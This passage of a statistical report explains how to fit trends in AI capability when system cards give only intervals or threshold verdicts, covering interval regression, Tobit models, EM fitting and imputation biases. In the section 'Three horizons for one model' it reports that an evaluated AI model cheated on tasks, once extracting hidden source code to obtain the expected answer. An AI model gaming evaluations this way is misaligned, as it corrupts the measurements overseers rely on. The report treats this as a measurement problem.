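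The formula also assumes that the errors of different models are independent, which is doubtful when they all attempt the same tasks. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) attributes its confidence intervals to the choice of about 230 tasks, which often shifts the estimates by a factor of two in either direction. If the suite happens to be easy, every model looks better, and the trend moves up without necessarily becoming steeper. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found a similar pattern for errors in the human completion times. A systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. Assuming independence therefore tends to overstate the uncertainty in the slope and understate it in the level.

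### "At least 16 hours"

METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. These figures seem to contradict each other, since the interval begins well below 16 hours.

The "at least" refers to the estimate. When METR added the model to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The suite had few very long tasks, and none over 30 hours. METR therefore did not give a precise number above 16, which makes the estimate right-censored at 16 hours. The interval expresses uncertainty about the true horizon, which could be 10 hours if the tasks happened to suit the model.

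An analyst should enter [16, ∞) for the estimate and use the interval [8.5, 55] only to calculate s, which is about 0.69 doublings. Entering [8.5, 55] for the estimate would be wrong at both ends, because METR's statement rules out an estimate of 9 hours but not one of 60 hours.

A harder test can turn a lower bound like this into an ordinary estimate. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An analyst who adopts a new estimate from a longer suite should, where possible, use that suite for the other models too, though this may shorten the series. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, it re-estimated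 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer available. The new horizons generally fell within the old confidence intervals.

### Three horizons for one model

The 11.3-hour figure for GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how METR scores cheating. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

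| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| count as failures (standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings. Newsroom America gives a pace of one doubling every four months for METR's original plot, which would make the gap about a year and a half of progress.

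Coding this as [11.3, 270] would be a mistake, because METR has published answers to three different questions, not bounds on a single unknown score. An analyst needs to choose one of those questions. For a trend in METR's horizons, the natural choice is 11.3 hours, because METR normally counts cheating as failure. The analyst can then refit the trend with the other figures to see how much the choice matters, entering "over 270" as right-censored. Ideally, each refit would score the other models by the same rule.

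METR considers none of the three figures robust, so fitting the trend without this model is also worthwhile. Based on the other benchmark results it saw and the long-term trend, METR believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, which is some evidence against taking 270 hours literally.

The same reasoning applies to the two scores for OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6, one with credit for refusals and one without. It also applies to choices in the statistical analysis. METR found that reasonable alternatives to its logistic curve lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Such a choice affects every model in the series, so it calls for a second fit of the whole trend rather than wider limits on one point.

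### The measured score and the true rate

If a developer reports that a model solved fewer than half of 45 tasks, the measured score is certainly below 50%, but the model's true success rate may be 50% or higher.

A model's "true rate" can mean its performance on a fixed set of questions or its performance on all the similar questions the test could have included. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is usually closer to what readers want to know about a dangerous capability.

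Suppose the developer draws n tasks at random from a large pool and the model tries each one once. If the true rate across the pool is p, the number solved, K, has a binomial distribution. The probability of solving k tasks or fewer is

P(K ≤ k) = Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j), summed over j = 0, 1, ..., k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j tasks the model solves. This is the binomial tail, and it gives the likelihood of the verdict for any true rate. For "fewer than half", k is the largest whole number below n/2. With 45 tasks, k is 22.

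If the true rate is 60%, the model will solve 27 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of √(45 × 0.6 × 0.4), or 3.29. A normal approximation treats the count as continuous, so "22 or fewer" becomes "below 22.5". That is 1.37 standard deviations below the mean, which has a probability of about 9%. The same calculation for other true rates gives:

| True rate | Chance of solving 22 or fewer of 45 |
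|---|---|
| 40% | 91% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 25% |
| 60% | 9% |
| 70% | 0.2% |

The verdict is therefore good evidence against a rate of 70% and weak evidence against 55%. Coding it as "the true rate is below 50%" would rule out both.

The interval [0%, 50%) is still right for y*, the measured score, and a trend fitted to measured scores can use it unchanged, with σ, the scatter, including the test's sampling noise. The analyst needs the binomial tail if the trend is meant to describe true rates, or if the tests differ so much in size that one value of σ can't describe them all.

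To fit a trend in true rates, the analyst assumes that each model's true rate, in logits, varies normally around μ with standard deviation σ. The likelihood of the verdict is then the binomial tail averaged over that distribution:

∫ P(K ≤ k | logit p = u) f(u) du,

where f is the normal density with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and σ now excludes the luck of the test. Suppose the trend value is 60% and σ is 0.5 logits. The chance that a model's true rate is below 50% is about 21%, and the chance that it solves fewer than half of 45 tasks is about 24%. The correction is small because models vary much more than the test does. If σ were 0.1, the first chance would be almost zero and the second about 10%.

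### Averaging over ten trials

A developer can reduce the effect of chance on a test score by repeating the test. If each of the 45 tasks had the same 60% chance of success on every attempt, ten trials would amount to 450 independent attempts. The standard deviation of the average score would fall from 7.3 to 2.3 percentage points, and the chance of an average below 50% would be less than one in 100,000.

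Real tasks differ in how reliably a model solves them. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A developer who runs the same 45 tasks again learns little about those the model always solves or never solves.

Nguyen and Fithian allow for this kind of dependence with a beta-binomial distribution, in which repeated attempts at a task are correlated and the total number of successes varies more than in a binomial. In a simplified version, with n tasks, m trials and a correlation ρ between two attempts at the same task, the variance of the average score is

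p(1 − p)/n × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].

More trials shrink only the second term in the brackets. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on each task in the mixed third, ρ would be 2/3. For a model with the same correlation and a true rate of 60%, ten trials per task would lower the standard deviation from 7.3 points to 6.1, and the chance of a misleading "below 50%" verdict from 9% to about 5%. Even with a thousand trials, that chance would stay close to 5%, because the remaining uncertainty comes from which 45 tasks the developer chose.

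Averaging reduces error much more if the analyst cares only about benchmark accuracy on those 45 tasks. The choice of tasks then adds no error, and averaging ten trials leaves a standard deviation of 1.3 points in this example.

However, averaging does not remove an error that all the trials share in either case. In *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, Jo and Wilson (2026) start from the classical idea that an observed score is a true score plus random error. They argue that AI scores also shift systematically with the wording of a question, the model's settings and its instructions. Benchmarks normally contain one wording of each question. If that wording lowers a model's score, averaging ten trials will only give a more precise estimate of the lowered score.

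### Zero out of 13

A published count needs no interval. When Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21 of 45 hard coding problems, an analyst working with single attempts can use only the j = 21 term of the binomial tail sum.

Counts of zero, such as Gemini 3 Pro's 0 out of 13 on Google's newer cyber challenges, are more tempting to treat as censored, because an ordinary regression on the logit scale can't accept them. An analyst might replace the zero with "below 1 in 13", or 7.7%. But the developer has withheld nothing, and the binomial likelihood accepts the count directly. If p is the chance that the model solves a challenge of this kind within the attempts allowed, the probability of solving none is

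(1 − p)^13.

The probability of the result is 51% if the true rate p is 5%, 25% if p is 10%, and 5% if p is 20%. A true rate of 10% is therefore quite compatible with the result, although a hard limit of 7.7% on the true rate would exclude it.

A perfect score works the same way. For 20 solved out of 20, the likelihood is p^20, where p is the true solve rate, and this is still 12% when p is 90%. The analyst therefore doesn't need to right-censor the score or choose where to put the limit.

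## How does a regression use an interval in place of a number?

An ordinary regression draws the line that comes closest to a set of known scores. A verdict such as "below 50%" gives no score from which to measure a distance, but an analyst can still calculate how probable the verdict would be if a proposed line were correct. Interval regression does this for every report in the series, exact or not, and selects the line that makes the whole set most probable. (If a card prints the number of tasks solved, the binomial likelihood is an alternative.)

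The model is a straight line with scatter:

y* = α + βt + ε.

Here t is the release date in years, α is the trend value at t = 0, β is the gain per year, and ε is how far one AI model's score is above or below the trend. The trend value for a given date is μ = α + βt. The analyst assumes that ε is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, independently for each model. The equation applies to every y*, including those that developers didn't publish.

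### The probability of each report

The calculation uses two functions of the standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Φ(z) is the probability of a value below z, and φ(z) is the height of the distribution's bell curve at z.

Suppose a developer reports a score below c. The score is below c when ε is less than c − μ, or equivalently when ε/σ is less than (c − μ)/σ. Since ε/σ has a standard normal distribution, the probability of this is Φ((c − μ)/σ). The probability of a score above c is 1 minus that value. For a band from L to U, the probability is that of a score below U minus that of a score below L.

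| Report | Contribution to the likelihood |
|---|---|
| exact score y | φ((y − μ)/σ) / σ |
| below c | Φ((c − μ)/σ) |
| above c | 1 − Φ((c − μ)/σ) |
| between L and U | Φ((U − μ)/σ) − Φ((L − μ)/σ) |

The normal distribution gives zero probability to any single point, so "below 50%" and "at most 50%" contribute the same amount. This is also why the first row of the table is a density and the other rows are probabilities.

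Densities and probabilities can go into the same formula because an exact score is a very narrow band. A printed 37% stands for any score from 36.5% to 37.5%. If the trend value is 0.2 logits and σ is 0.5, the band formula gives this range a probability of 0.0117. The density at 37% is 0.273, and multiplying it by the width of the range, 0.0429 logits, also gives 0.0117. The width is the same for every line the analyst tries, so using the density alone doesn't change which line fits best.

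The likelihood of a proposed line is the product of the contributions from all the models. Analysts normally take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

ln L = Σ ln[φ((yᵢ − μᵢ)/σ) / σ], over the exact scores,

  + Σ ln Φ((Uᵢ − μᵢ)/σ), over the left-censored scores,

  + Σ ln[1 − Φ((Lᵢ − μᵢ)/σ)], over the right-censored scores,

  + Σ ln[Φ((Uᵢ − μᵢ)/σ) − Φ((Lᵢ − μᵢ)/σ)], over the interval-censored scores.

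The manual page for *intreg*, Stata's interval regression command, gives the same four sums with optional weights. To get the total, the analyst takes the logarithm of how probable each report is under the line and adds up the results. The maximum-likelihood estimates are the values of α, β and σ that give the highest total.

If every score is exact, the best line is the ordinary least-squares line. A missing score is an interval from −∞ to ∞, which has probability 1 under any line. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so a model with a missing score adds nothing to the total.

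When a result has its own standard error s, as METR's time horizons do, the regression uses √(σ² + s²) in place of σ. For Claude Mythos Preview's "at least 16 hours", s is about 0.69 doublings. If the trend value is 12 hours and σ is 0.5 doublings, the probability of an estimate above 16 hours is 20% with σ alone and 31% with s included. Including s therefore makes the report weaker evidence that the trend is too low.

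### The three virology zones

For example, Anthropic's thresholds for its long virology tasks are 50% and 80%, or 0 and 1.386 in logits. Suppose the trend value for a model's release date is 0.2 logits, or 55%, and σ is 0.5.

The 50% threshold is (0.2 − 0)/0.5 = 0.4 standard deviations below the trend value, so the probability of a lower score is Φ(−0.4) = 0.345. The 80% threshold is (1.386 − 0.2)/0.5 = 2.37 standard deviations above the trend value, so the probability of a higher score is 0.009. The middle zone has the remaining 0.647. The next table compares these probabilities with those from a second proposed line, on which the trend value is 1.0 logits, or 73%.

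| Verdict | Probability if μ = 0.2 | Probability if μ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| below 50% | 0.345 | 0.023 |
| 50% to 80% | 0.647 | 0.757 |
| above 80% | 0.009 | 0.220 |

A verdict of "above 80%" is about 25 times more probable under the higher line, so it raises that line's log-likelihood by 3.2 relative to the lower line's. A verdict of "below 50%" is 15 times more probable under the lower line. A verdict in the middle zone is nearly as probable under one line as under the other, so it would change the difference in log-likelihood very little.

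### The score that a verdict implies

To find the best line, the analyst sets the derivatives of the log-likelihood to zero. Statisticians call the results score equations, though they have nothing to do with test scores. For an exact score y, the derivative with respect to μ is

(y − μ)/σ².

This is the distance from the line to the score, divided by the variance. For an interval, the analyst differentiates the logarithm of the area under the normal curve f between L and U:

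d/dμ ln ∫ f(u) du = ∫ f(u) (u − μ)/σ² du / ∫ f(u) du = (m − μ)/σ²,

where every integral runs from L to U and m is the mean of y* given that it lies in the interval. The two derivatives have the same form, with m in place of y. An interval therefore affects the position of the line exactly as a measured score of m would, as long as m comes from the current values of μ and σ.

The value of m follows from the formula for the mean of a normal distribution cut off at both ends. With a = (L − μ)/σ and b = (U − μ)/σ,

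m = μ + σ [φ(a) − φ(b)] / [Φ(b) − Φ(a)].

Nelson (1976), in *On a General Computer Algorithm for the Analysis of Models*, derives the integral behind this formula. For one-sided verdicts, one of the φ terms vanishes:

"below c": m = μ − σ φ(z)/Φ(z),

"above c": m = μ + σ φ(z)/[1 − Φ(z)],

where z = (c − μ)/σ. The Mills ratio is [1 − Φ(z)]/φ(z), so the fraction in the second formula is its inverse. The fraction in the first is the same inverse ratio at −z.

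For the virology zones, with μ = 0.2 and σ = 0.5, the implied scores are:

| Verdict | m in logits | m as a percentage | Distance from the trend value |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 50% | −0.334 | 41.7% | −0.534 |
| 50% to 80% | 0.466 | 61.5% | +0.266 |
| above 80% | 1.554 | 82.5% | +1.354 |

If the trend value is 55%, a score above 80% would be so unusual that it would probably be only just above 80%, so m is 82.5% rather than near 90%. The implied scores, weighted by the probabilities of the three verdicts, average exactly 0.2, the trend value.

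The same verdict can imply different scores at different points on the line. Suppose a developer reports "below 50%" for a model whose trend value is 37%. With σ still at 0.5, the implied score is 34%, only 0.13 logits from the line. If the trend value is 80%, the implied score is 46%, which is 1.54 logits from the line, so the second verdict affects the line's position nearly twelve times as much. A fixed substitute, such as the midpoint or the threshold, would give the same score in both cases.

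### Fitting by repeated least squares

The implied scores depend on the line, and the line depends on the implied scores. The EM algorithm (for expectation and maximisation) deals with this by alternating between the two:

1. Choose starting values for α, β and σ, for example from a line through the exact scores.
2. For each censored score, calculate the conditional mean m and the conditional variance v under the current fit.
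3. Fit an ordinary least-squares line to the exact scores and the values of m.
4. Set the new σ² to the average squared distance from this line, after adding v to the squared distance for each censored score.
5. Return to step 2 and continue until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose a developer reports "below 50%" for a model released at t = 0, and models released one, two and three years later have exact scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 1.7 logits (about 71%, 60% and 85%). The line fitted to the three exact scores is 0.2 + 0.4t, so the trend value for the first model starts at 0.2. To keep the arithmetic short, σ stays at 0.5.

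| Round | Trend value at t = 0 | Implied score | New trend value at t = 0 | New slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | −0.334 | −0.174 | 0.560 |
| 2 | −0.174 | −0.469 | −0.268 | 0.601 |
| 3 | −0.268 | −0.514 | −0.300 | 0.614 |
| final | −0.317 | −0.538 | −0.317 | 0.621 |

After six rounds, the trend value is within 0.001 logits of its final level. It has fallen from 55% to 42%, and the implied score from 42% to 37%. The lower starting point makes the later progress steeper, so the slope has risen from 0.4 to 0.62 logits a year. The verdict has therefore raised the estimated rate of progress by more than half, even though the developer never published the first model's score.

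The variance in step 4 matters because the implied score is only an average of the values y* could take. In the first round of this example, v is 0.071, a standard deviation of 0.27 logits. An analyst who left v out would treat the first model's score as known and tend to underestimate σ.

In his survey *Tobit Models* (1982), Amemiya traces the EM algorithm to Hartley (1958) and a more general version to Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977). He shows that the likelihood never falls from one round to the next, and that the algorithm stays at the maximum-likelihood estimates once it reaches them. The conditions he gives for guaranteed convergence don't always hold for a Tobit model, but they do in large samples with a good starting point. He also cites a simulation by Schmee and Hahn in which the algorithm converged well.

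Most software uses a faster method, such as Newton–Raphson, which chooses each step from the slope and curvature of the log-likelihood. Amemiya reports Olsen's result that the Tobit log-likelihood is concave when written in terms of α/σ, β/σ and 1/σ, so the search can't get stuck on a lower peak. The log-likelihood for interval-censored scores is also concave in these parameters. Nelson explains that the curvature at the maximum also gives approximate standard errors.

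Bayesian analysts can use a related method called data augmentation. The program draws a random value of y* from the part of the normal curve inside the interval, instead of filling in the mean m. It then draws new values of α, β and σ given the completed data, and repeats both steps thousands of times. The spread of the draws shows how uncertain each quantity is, including each unreported score. In *Scalable Variable Selection and Model Averaging for Latent Regression Models*, Zens and Steel (2025) note that data augmentation typically makes inference in such models flexible and straightforward. But they consider that simulation requires too much computation when comparing many candidate models on large datasets, so they propose a faster approximation.

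### From household spending to grouped outcomes

Economists developed these methods for data on households. James Tobin presented the first of them in *Estimation of Relationships for Limited Dependent Variables* (*Econometrica*, volume 26, issue 1, 1958). According to Amemiya, Tobin studied 735 households and tried to explain the share of income they spent on durable goods using the age of the head of the household and the household's liquid assets. Spending can't be negative, so a straight line fits the data badly when many households spend nothing.

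Tobin assumed an underlying variable y* that follows a straight line and can be negative. A household that spends nothing has a y* at or below the limit and contributes a Φ term to the likelihood, while a household that spends something contributes a density. Arthur Goldberger later named this the Tobit model because it resembles probit, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes.

In Tobin's data, y* is hypothetical for a household that bought nothing. Amemiya describes it as the amount the household would choose if it could ignore the minimum price of a durable good. For a system card, y* is normally a real test result in the developer's files, which makes the slope easier to interpret. Tobin's β describes the underlying variable, and actual spending responds less steeply because some households stay at zero. In a capability trend, β is the yearly change in the scores themselves, which is what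 the analyst wants to know.

Rosett and Nelson (1975), in *Estimation of the two-limit probit regression model*, extended the Tobit model to outcomes with a limit at each end. Nelson's 1976 article gives the example of health insurance for people on Medicare, the US public programme for older people. Everyone received a minimum level of cover and could buy more, up to a maximum. The data therefore had a group at the bottom limit, a group at the top and exact values in between. Nelson calls such outcomes "truncated", but this report calls them censored because every person appears in the data.

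Two of Nelson's extensions are especially relevant to system cards. First, an analyst can still fit the line if the values between the limits are also unobserved, provided the limits are known numbers. A reader who knows only which of Anthropic's three virology zones each model fell into is in this situation. Second, the limits can differ between observations. In Nelson's example, a job seeker accepts an offer only if it meets their wage expectation, so each decision shows whether the unobserved expectation was above or below that offer. The likelihood can likewise handle Anthropic's change of threshold from 4.5 to 1.8 critical failures in its biology trial, because each verdict enters with its own limit.

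Stewart (1983), in *On Least Squares Estimation when the Dependent Variable is Grouped*, considered data in which each outcome is known only by the range it falls in, as when a survey records income in brackets. In an earlier version of the article, Stewart assumed that the lowest and highest ranges were open-ended, so the data included left-, right- and interval-censored outcomes. He described a least-squares algorithm that reaches the maximum-likelihood estimate.

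Modern interval regression combines these cases. The manual for *intreg* describes it as a generalisation of Tobit. If every score is either exact or below a limit, the log-likelihood reduces to its first two sums, which are the Tobit log-likelihood. Stata's *tobit* command also accepts limits that vary across observations. Interval regression adds the fourth sum, for scores that lie between two limits.

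An example in the *intreg* manual shows that the method can work without any exact outcomes. The data are fictional incomes for 488 women, of whom 14 earned $5,000 or less, 6 earned more than $50,000, and 468 fell in brackets in between. The regression estimates that an extra year of schooling raises expected income by $1,335, with a standard error of $136. A trend in AI scores will have far fewer observations.

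Machine-learning researchers also use the name "interval regression" for methods that don't assume a normal distribution. Nguyen and Hocking (2025), in *Interval Regression*, compared seven such methods on 39 datasets and found that none was best for all of them. Most of the methods penalise a prediction for falling outside its interval. The penalty for a prediction ŷ is typically

max(0, L − ŷ + e)² + max(0, ŷ − U + e)²,

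where e is a safety margin. If e is zero, a prediction anywhere inside the interval has no penalty. A verdict of "below 50%" would then have no effect on a trend value of 37%, whereas the normal likelihood still moves it down a little. That small movement relies on the assumed shape of the scatter, so the penalty method is more cautious. But it gives no estimate of σ, and an analyst couldn't use it to calculate how probable a verdict was.

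### Choosing the scale

The likelihood formulas apply to any scale on which the trend is straight and the scatter is normal with a constant σ. Ordinary percentages rarely meet these conditions near 0% or 100%. If the trend value is 95% and σ is 12 percentage points, a normal distribution puts about a third of scores above 100%.

A regression on the percentage scale can also make a high score count as evidence against a steep trend. If an analyst codes "above 80%" as 80 to 100, the verdict has a probability of 56% when the trend value is 95%, but only 20% when it is 110%, because most of the curve then lies above 100%. Leaving the upper limit open would fix this, but the model would still predict impossible scores.

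The logit scale avoids these problems, and in percentage terms its scatter narrows near 0% and 100%. If σ is 0.5 logits, one standard deviation on either side of 50% covers 38% to 62%, but around 95% it covers only 92% to 97%. This seems reasonable for pass rates, since two models can't differ by 20 points if both score above 90%.

Speedups and time horizons have a lower limit of zero but no upper limit, and they tend to grow by multiplication, so analysts usually take their logarithms. In base 2, the slope β is the number of doublings per year, and the doubling time in months is 12/β. A slope of 3 would mean a doubling every four months. If σ is 0.5 doublings, one standard deviation is a factor of 1.41 in either direction, whether the trend value is ten minutes or ten hours.

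Whatever scale the regression uses, the analyst converts the limits in the same way as the exact scores. The logit and the logarithm both preserve order, so a score below a 50% limit is still below it after both are converted. The conversion doesn't preserve midpoints, but the likelihood doesn't use them.

The choice of scale can greatly affect the fit. In the *intreg* example, switching from dollars to the logarithm of dollars raised the log-likelihood from −856.3 to −773.4. The manual compares this with an ordered probit model, which uses only the order of the income brackets and estimates its own cut-offs between them. That model reached −763.3, so the log-scale model fit nearly as well as one that doesn't depend on the scale.

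These comparisons are fair because every woman's income was in a bracket, so every contribution to the likelihood was a probability. An exact score contributes a density, which depends on the units, so it needs a correction. If p is a score as a proportion, its density is the density of its logit divided by p(1 − p). To compare a logit fit with a fit to raw proportions, the analyst subtracts ln(p(1 − p)) from the logit fit's log-likelihood for each exact score. For a score of 80%, this adds 1.83. Censored scores need no correction.

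### Software

Several standard programs fit interval regressions, so an analyst doesn't need to write the algorithm. The programs differ mainly in how the analyst enters the limits. The table is for limits that the analyst has already converted from percentages to logits.

| Report | `intreg` in Stata | `survreg` in R | brms in R |
|---|---|---|---|
| "37%" | −0.532, −0.532 | −0.532, −0.532 | y = −0.532, "none" |
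| "below 50%" | missing, 0 | NA, 0 | y = 0, "left" |
| "above 80%" | 1.386, missing | 1.386, NA | y = 1.386, "right" |
| "50% to 80%" | 0, 1.386 | 0, 1.386 | y = 0, y2 = 1.386, "interval" |

In Stata, the command `intreg lower upper t` fits the trend, where `lower` and `upper` are the columns of limits. A missing lower limit means −∞ and a missing upper limit means ∞. If both are missing, Stata drops the score from the regression. This includes a printed score of 100%, because its logit is infinite and Stata stores it as missing in both columns. To treat that score as right-censored, an analyst has to enter a finite lower limit.

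For durations, Stata also has the `stintreg` command, which takes the original times instead of their logarithms. Yang (2018) shows that the lower limit of a left-censored duration can then be either zero or missing. With `intreg`, the analyst must take logarithms first, so the lower limit has to be missing because zero has no logarithm.

R's `survreg` function comes from a survival analysis package, so its vocabulary concerns times and events. The analyst combines the limits with `Surv(lower, upper, type = "interval2")` and sets the distribution to `"gaussian"`. Without the second setting, `survreg` uses a Weibull distribution, which is meant for positive durations and isn't suitable for logits. The output lists σ as "scale".

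The brms package fits Bayesian regressions in R. In its formula `y | cens(type, y2) ~ t`, the column `y` holds the score or limit, `type` holds the type of censoring, and `y2` holds the upper limit of a band. brms translates the formula into Stan, a language for Bayesian models, which an analyst can also write directly. In Stan, `normal_lcdf` gives the logarithm of the Φ term for "below c", and `normal_lccdf` does the same for "above c". For a band, `log_diff_exp` takes the logarithms of two probabilities and returns the logarithm of their difference. The analyst can instead declare each unreported score as a parameter bounded by the interval's limits, and Stan will estimate it along with the trend.

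Rounding can cause errors in a hand-coded version of the band formula. If both limits are more than about eight standard deviations above the trend value, a computer rounds both Φ terms to 1, and their difference becomes zero. Its logarithm is then −∞, and the search for the best line may fail. This can happen at an early step, when the starting line lies far from one of the bands. Because the normal curve is symmetric, the analyst can calculate Φ(−a) − Φ(−b) instead, which gives the same probability without the loss of precision.

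## What goes wrong when a midpoint or the threshold stands in for the interval?

An analyst without interval regression can still draw a trend by replacing each verdict with a single number and fitting an ordinary least-squares line as if every score were exact. Threshold imputation replaces "below 50%" with 50%, and midpoint imputation replaces it with 25%, the middle of the 0% to 50% range.

Environmental chemists have long made the same substitution for concentrations too low for their instruments to detect. *Fabricating data* (Helsel, 2006) summarises two decades of research on this habit and concludes that it often obscures real trends and can also produce false ones. Both errors result from how least squares calculates a slope.

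### How a miss changes the slope

The least-squares slope is

b = Σ(t − t̄) y / Σ(t − t̄)²,

where t̄ is the average release date. Suppose the analyst enters y* + δ where the unreported score is y*. The miss, δ, is the substitute minus the unreported score, and it is zero for an exact score. With y* + δ in the formula, the slope becomes the one that the real scores would have given, plus Σ(t − t̄)δ / Σ(t − t̄)². Averaging over the scatter gives the bias:

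Σ(t − t̄) E[δ] / Σ(t − t̄)²,

where E[δ] is the average miss for a model released on that date.

For five models released a year apart, the denominator is 10. The first model came out two years before the average date, so a miss of +1 logit on it lowers the slope by 0.2 logits a year, and the same miss on the last model raises the slope by the same amount. On the middle model, it doesn't affect the slope but lifts the whole line by 0.2 logits.

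If all five models have the same miss, the terms cancel and the line shifts without tilting. This seldom happens in a series that mixes verdicts with exact scores, because the exact scores have no miss. Sköld (2023), in *Trend detection with non-detects in long-term monitoring, a mixed model approach*, points out that if a pollutant's concentration isn't changing and the detection limit stays the same, the average miss is the same every year, so midpoints don't create a false trend. Midpoints can therefore work in a test of whether there is any trend. But someone studying AI capabilities usually wants to know how fast they are rising, and the argument doesn't show that midpoints are safe for estimating that rate.

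### Threshold imputation

Threshold imputation replaces the unknown score with the threshold c, so it overstates every score reported as "below c" and understates every score reported as "above c". The effect of each error on the slope depends on when the developer released the model.

| Verdict | Early in the series | Late in the series |
|---|---|---|
| "below c", entered as c | slope too low | slope too high |
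| "above c", entered as c | slope too high | slope too low |

When capabilities are rising, "below" verdicts tend to come early and "above" verdicts late, so replacing either with the threshold flattens the fitted line. In the next example, the odds of success double each year, a slope of 0.693 logits a year. The developer publishes the middle of five scores and gives only verdicts for the other four.

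| Year | Unreported or exact score | Published | Entered | δ in logits | (t − t̄)δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | "below 50%" | 50% | +1.386 | −2.773 |
| 1 | 33.3% | "below 50%" | 50% | +0.693 | −0.693 |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 66.7% | "above 50%" | 50% | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| 4 | 80% | "above 50%" | 50% | −1.386 | −2.773 |

The last column sums to −6.93. Dividing by 10 gives a bias of −0.693, which exactly cancels the true slope. The analyst would report no progress over a period in which the odds of success rose sixteenfold.

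The opposite error can occur when a developer reports exact scores for its older models but says only that the newest one is "below the threshold". Imputing the threshold then gives the newest model too high a score, which makes progress look faster than it was.

A change of threshold can create an apparent trend by itself. In Anthropic's biology trial, fewer critical failures meant a more capable model. If both cards had reported only "threshold not reached", substituting the threshold for the result would have given 4.5 failures and then 1.8, an apparent fall of 60%. Midpoints would have given 11.25 and 9.9, a smaller but still spurious improvement. Sköld describes the same problem in Swedish pollution records. One laboratory reported uncertain low readings, and the laboratory that replaced it in 2007 gave only an upper limit for them. Midpoint substitution is then likely to make the new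 reporting rule look like a change in the fish.

### Midpoint imputation

A midpoint can be too high or too low, so the direction of the bias is harder to predict. Suppose a developer publishes the same five statements as in the table: two of "below 50%", an exact 50%, and two of "above 50%". The midpoints are 25% and 75%, or −1.099 and 1.099 in logits, and the fitted slope is 0.659 logits a year. Very different series of scores could lie behind those statements:

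| Growth in the odds each year | First and last scores | True slope | Midpoint slope | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41 times | 33% and 67% | 0.347 | 0.659 | +90% |
| 2 times | 20% and 80% | 0.693 | 0.659 | −5% |
| 4 times | 6% and 94% | 1.386 | 0.659 | −52% |

The midpoint slope is nearly right in the second row, but only by luck. Interval regression couldn't identify the true slope from these five statements either. But if the scatter is small, its likelihood would be almost the same for all three slopes, so the analyst would see that the data don't determine the slope. Midpoint imputation returns one number with no indication of this uncertainty.

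Using the midpoint also makes an assumption about how the unreported scores are distributed. Cameron notes in *Benefits of Monte Carlo Imputation of Non-detects in Environmental Data* that half the reporting limit is the expected value if undetected concentrations are spread evenly between zero and the limit. For a system card, this would make a model "below 50%" as likely to score 2% as 48%, whatever its release date. In interval regression, the conditional mean given a score below 50% moves with the trend. When σ is 0.5 logits, that mean is 25% only if the trend value is also about 25%. The midpoint is therefore too high for earlier, weaker models and too low for later ones.

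### A false plateau

The problem grows once models score above a test's threshold. If every new release is reported as "above 80%", every midpoint is 90%, or 2.197 logits, no matter how quickly the real scores are rising.

Suppose one model is released each year and the true trend rises by 1 logit a year from 50%. The first two models have exact scores of 50% and 73%, and all later ones are reported as "above 80%". If each "above 80%" is replaced with its midpoint, 90%, the fitted slope with three models is 1.10, slightly too steep. It falls to 0.78 with four models, 0.42 with six, and 0.17 with ten. The estimate gets worse as models are added because the midpoints make progress appear to stop at 90%.

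Sköld found this pattern in reverse in measurements of the pesticide lindane in Baltic herring. Sweden began phasing out lindane in the 1970s and banned it completely in 1989. Concentrations at one monitoring site then fell steadily until the mid-2000s, when they reached the lowest level the laboratory could quantify. The last measurable value came from 2008. Sköld fitted the trend repeatedly, adding a year at a time up to 2030 and filling in future years with random draws from earlier limits. The two substitution methods, which used the limit divided by 2 or by √2, gave trends that weakened toward zero as years were added. The trends from the censored regressions settled within a few years of 2008, because the fitted decline already predicted further reports of "below the limit".

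Of the studies here, this is the closest parallel to a capability trend, because it fits a straight line over time to a logarithmic outcome with one-sided limits. But Sköld had between 12 and 20 fish for each year at that site, whereas a series of system cards has one score per model. He also warns that nobody can test whether the straight line continues beyond the last measured value. The stable estimate after 2008 depends on assuming that it does, as would a capability trend extended through years when the cards report only "above 80%".

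### The middle depends on the scale

The interval from 0% to 50% runs from −∞ to 0 in logits, so it has no midpoint on that scale. An analyst who wants one has to find the midpoint on another scale and convert it, or choose an arbitrary lower limit, and the result depends heavily on that choice.

| Substitute for "below 50%" | Score | In logits |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 50% | 0 |
| Middle of the odds, 0 to 1 | 33.3% | −0.693 |
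| Middle of the percentages, 0% to 50% | 25% | −1.099 |
| Middle of the logits, with a floor of 1% | 9.1% | −2.298 |
| Middle of the logits, with a floor of 0.1% | 3.1% | −3.453 |

The last two rows differ only in a floor that the analyst made up. In a series of five yearly models, using one row's midpoint rather than the other's for the first model would change the slope by 0.23 logits a year. Interval regression avoids this choice because its likelihood doesn't use midpoints.

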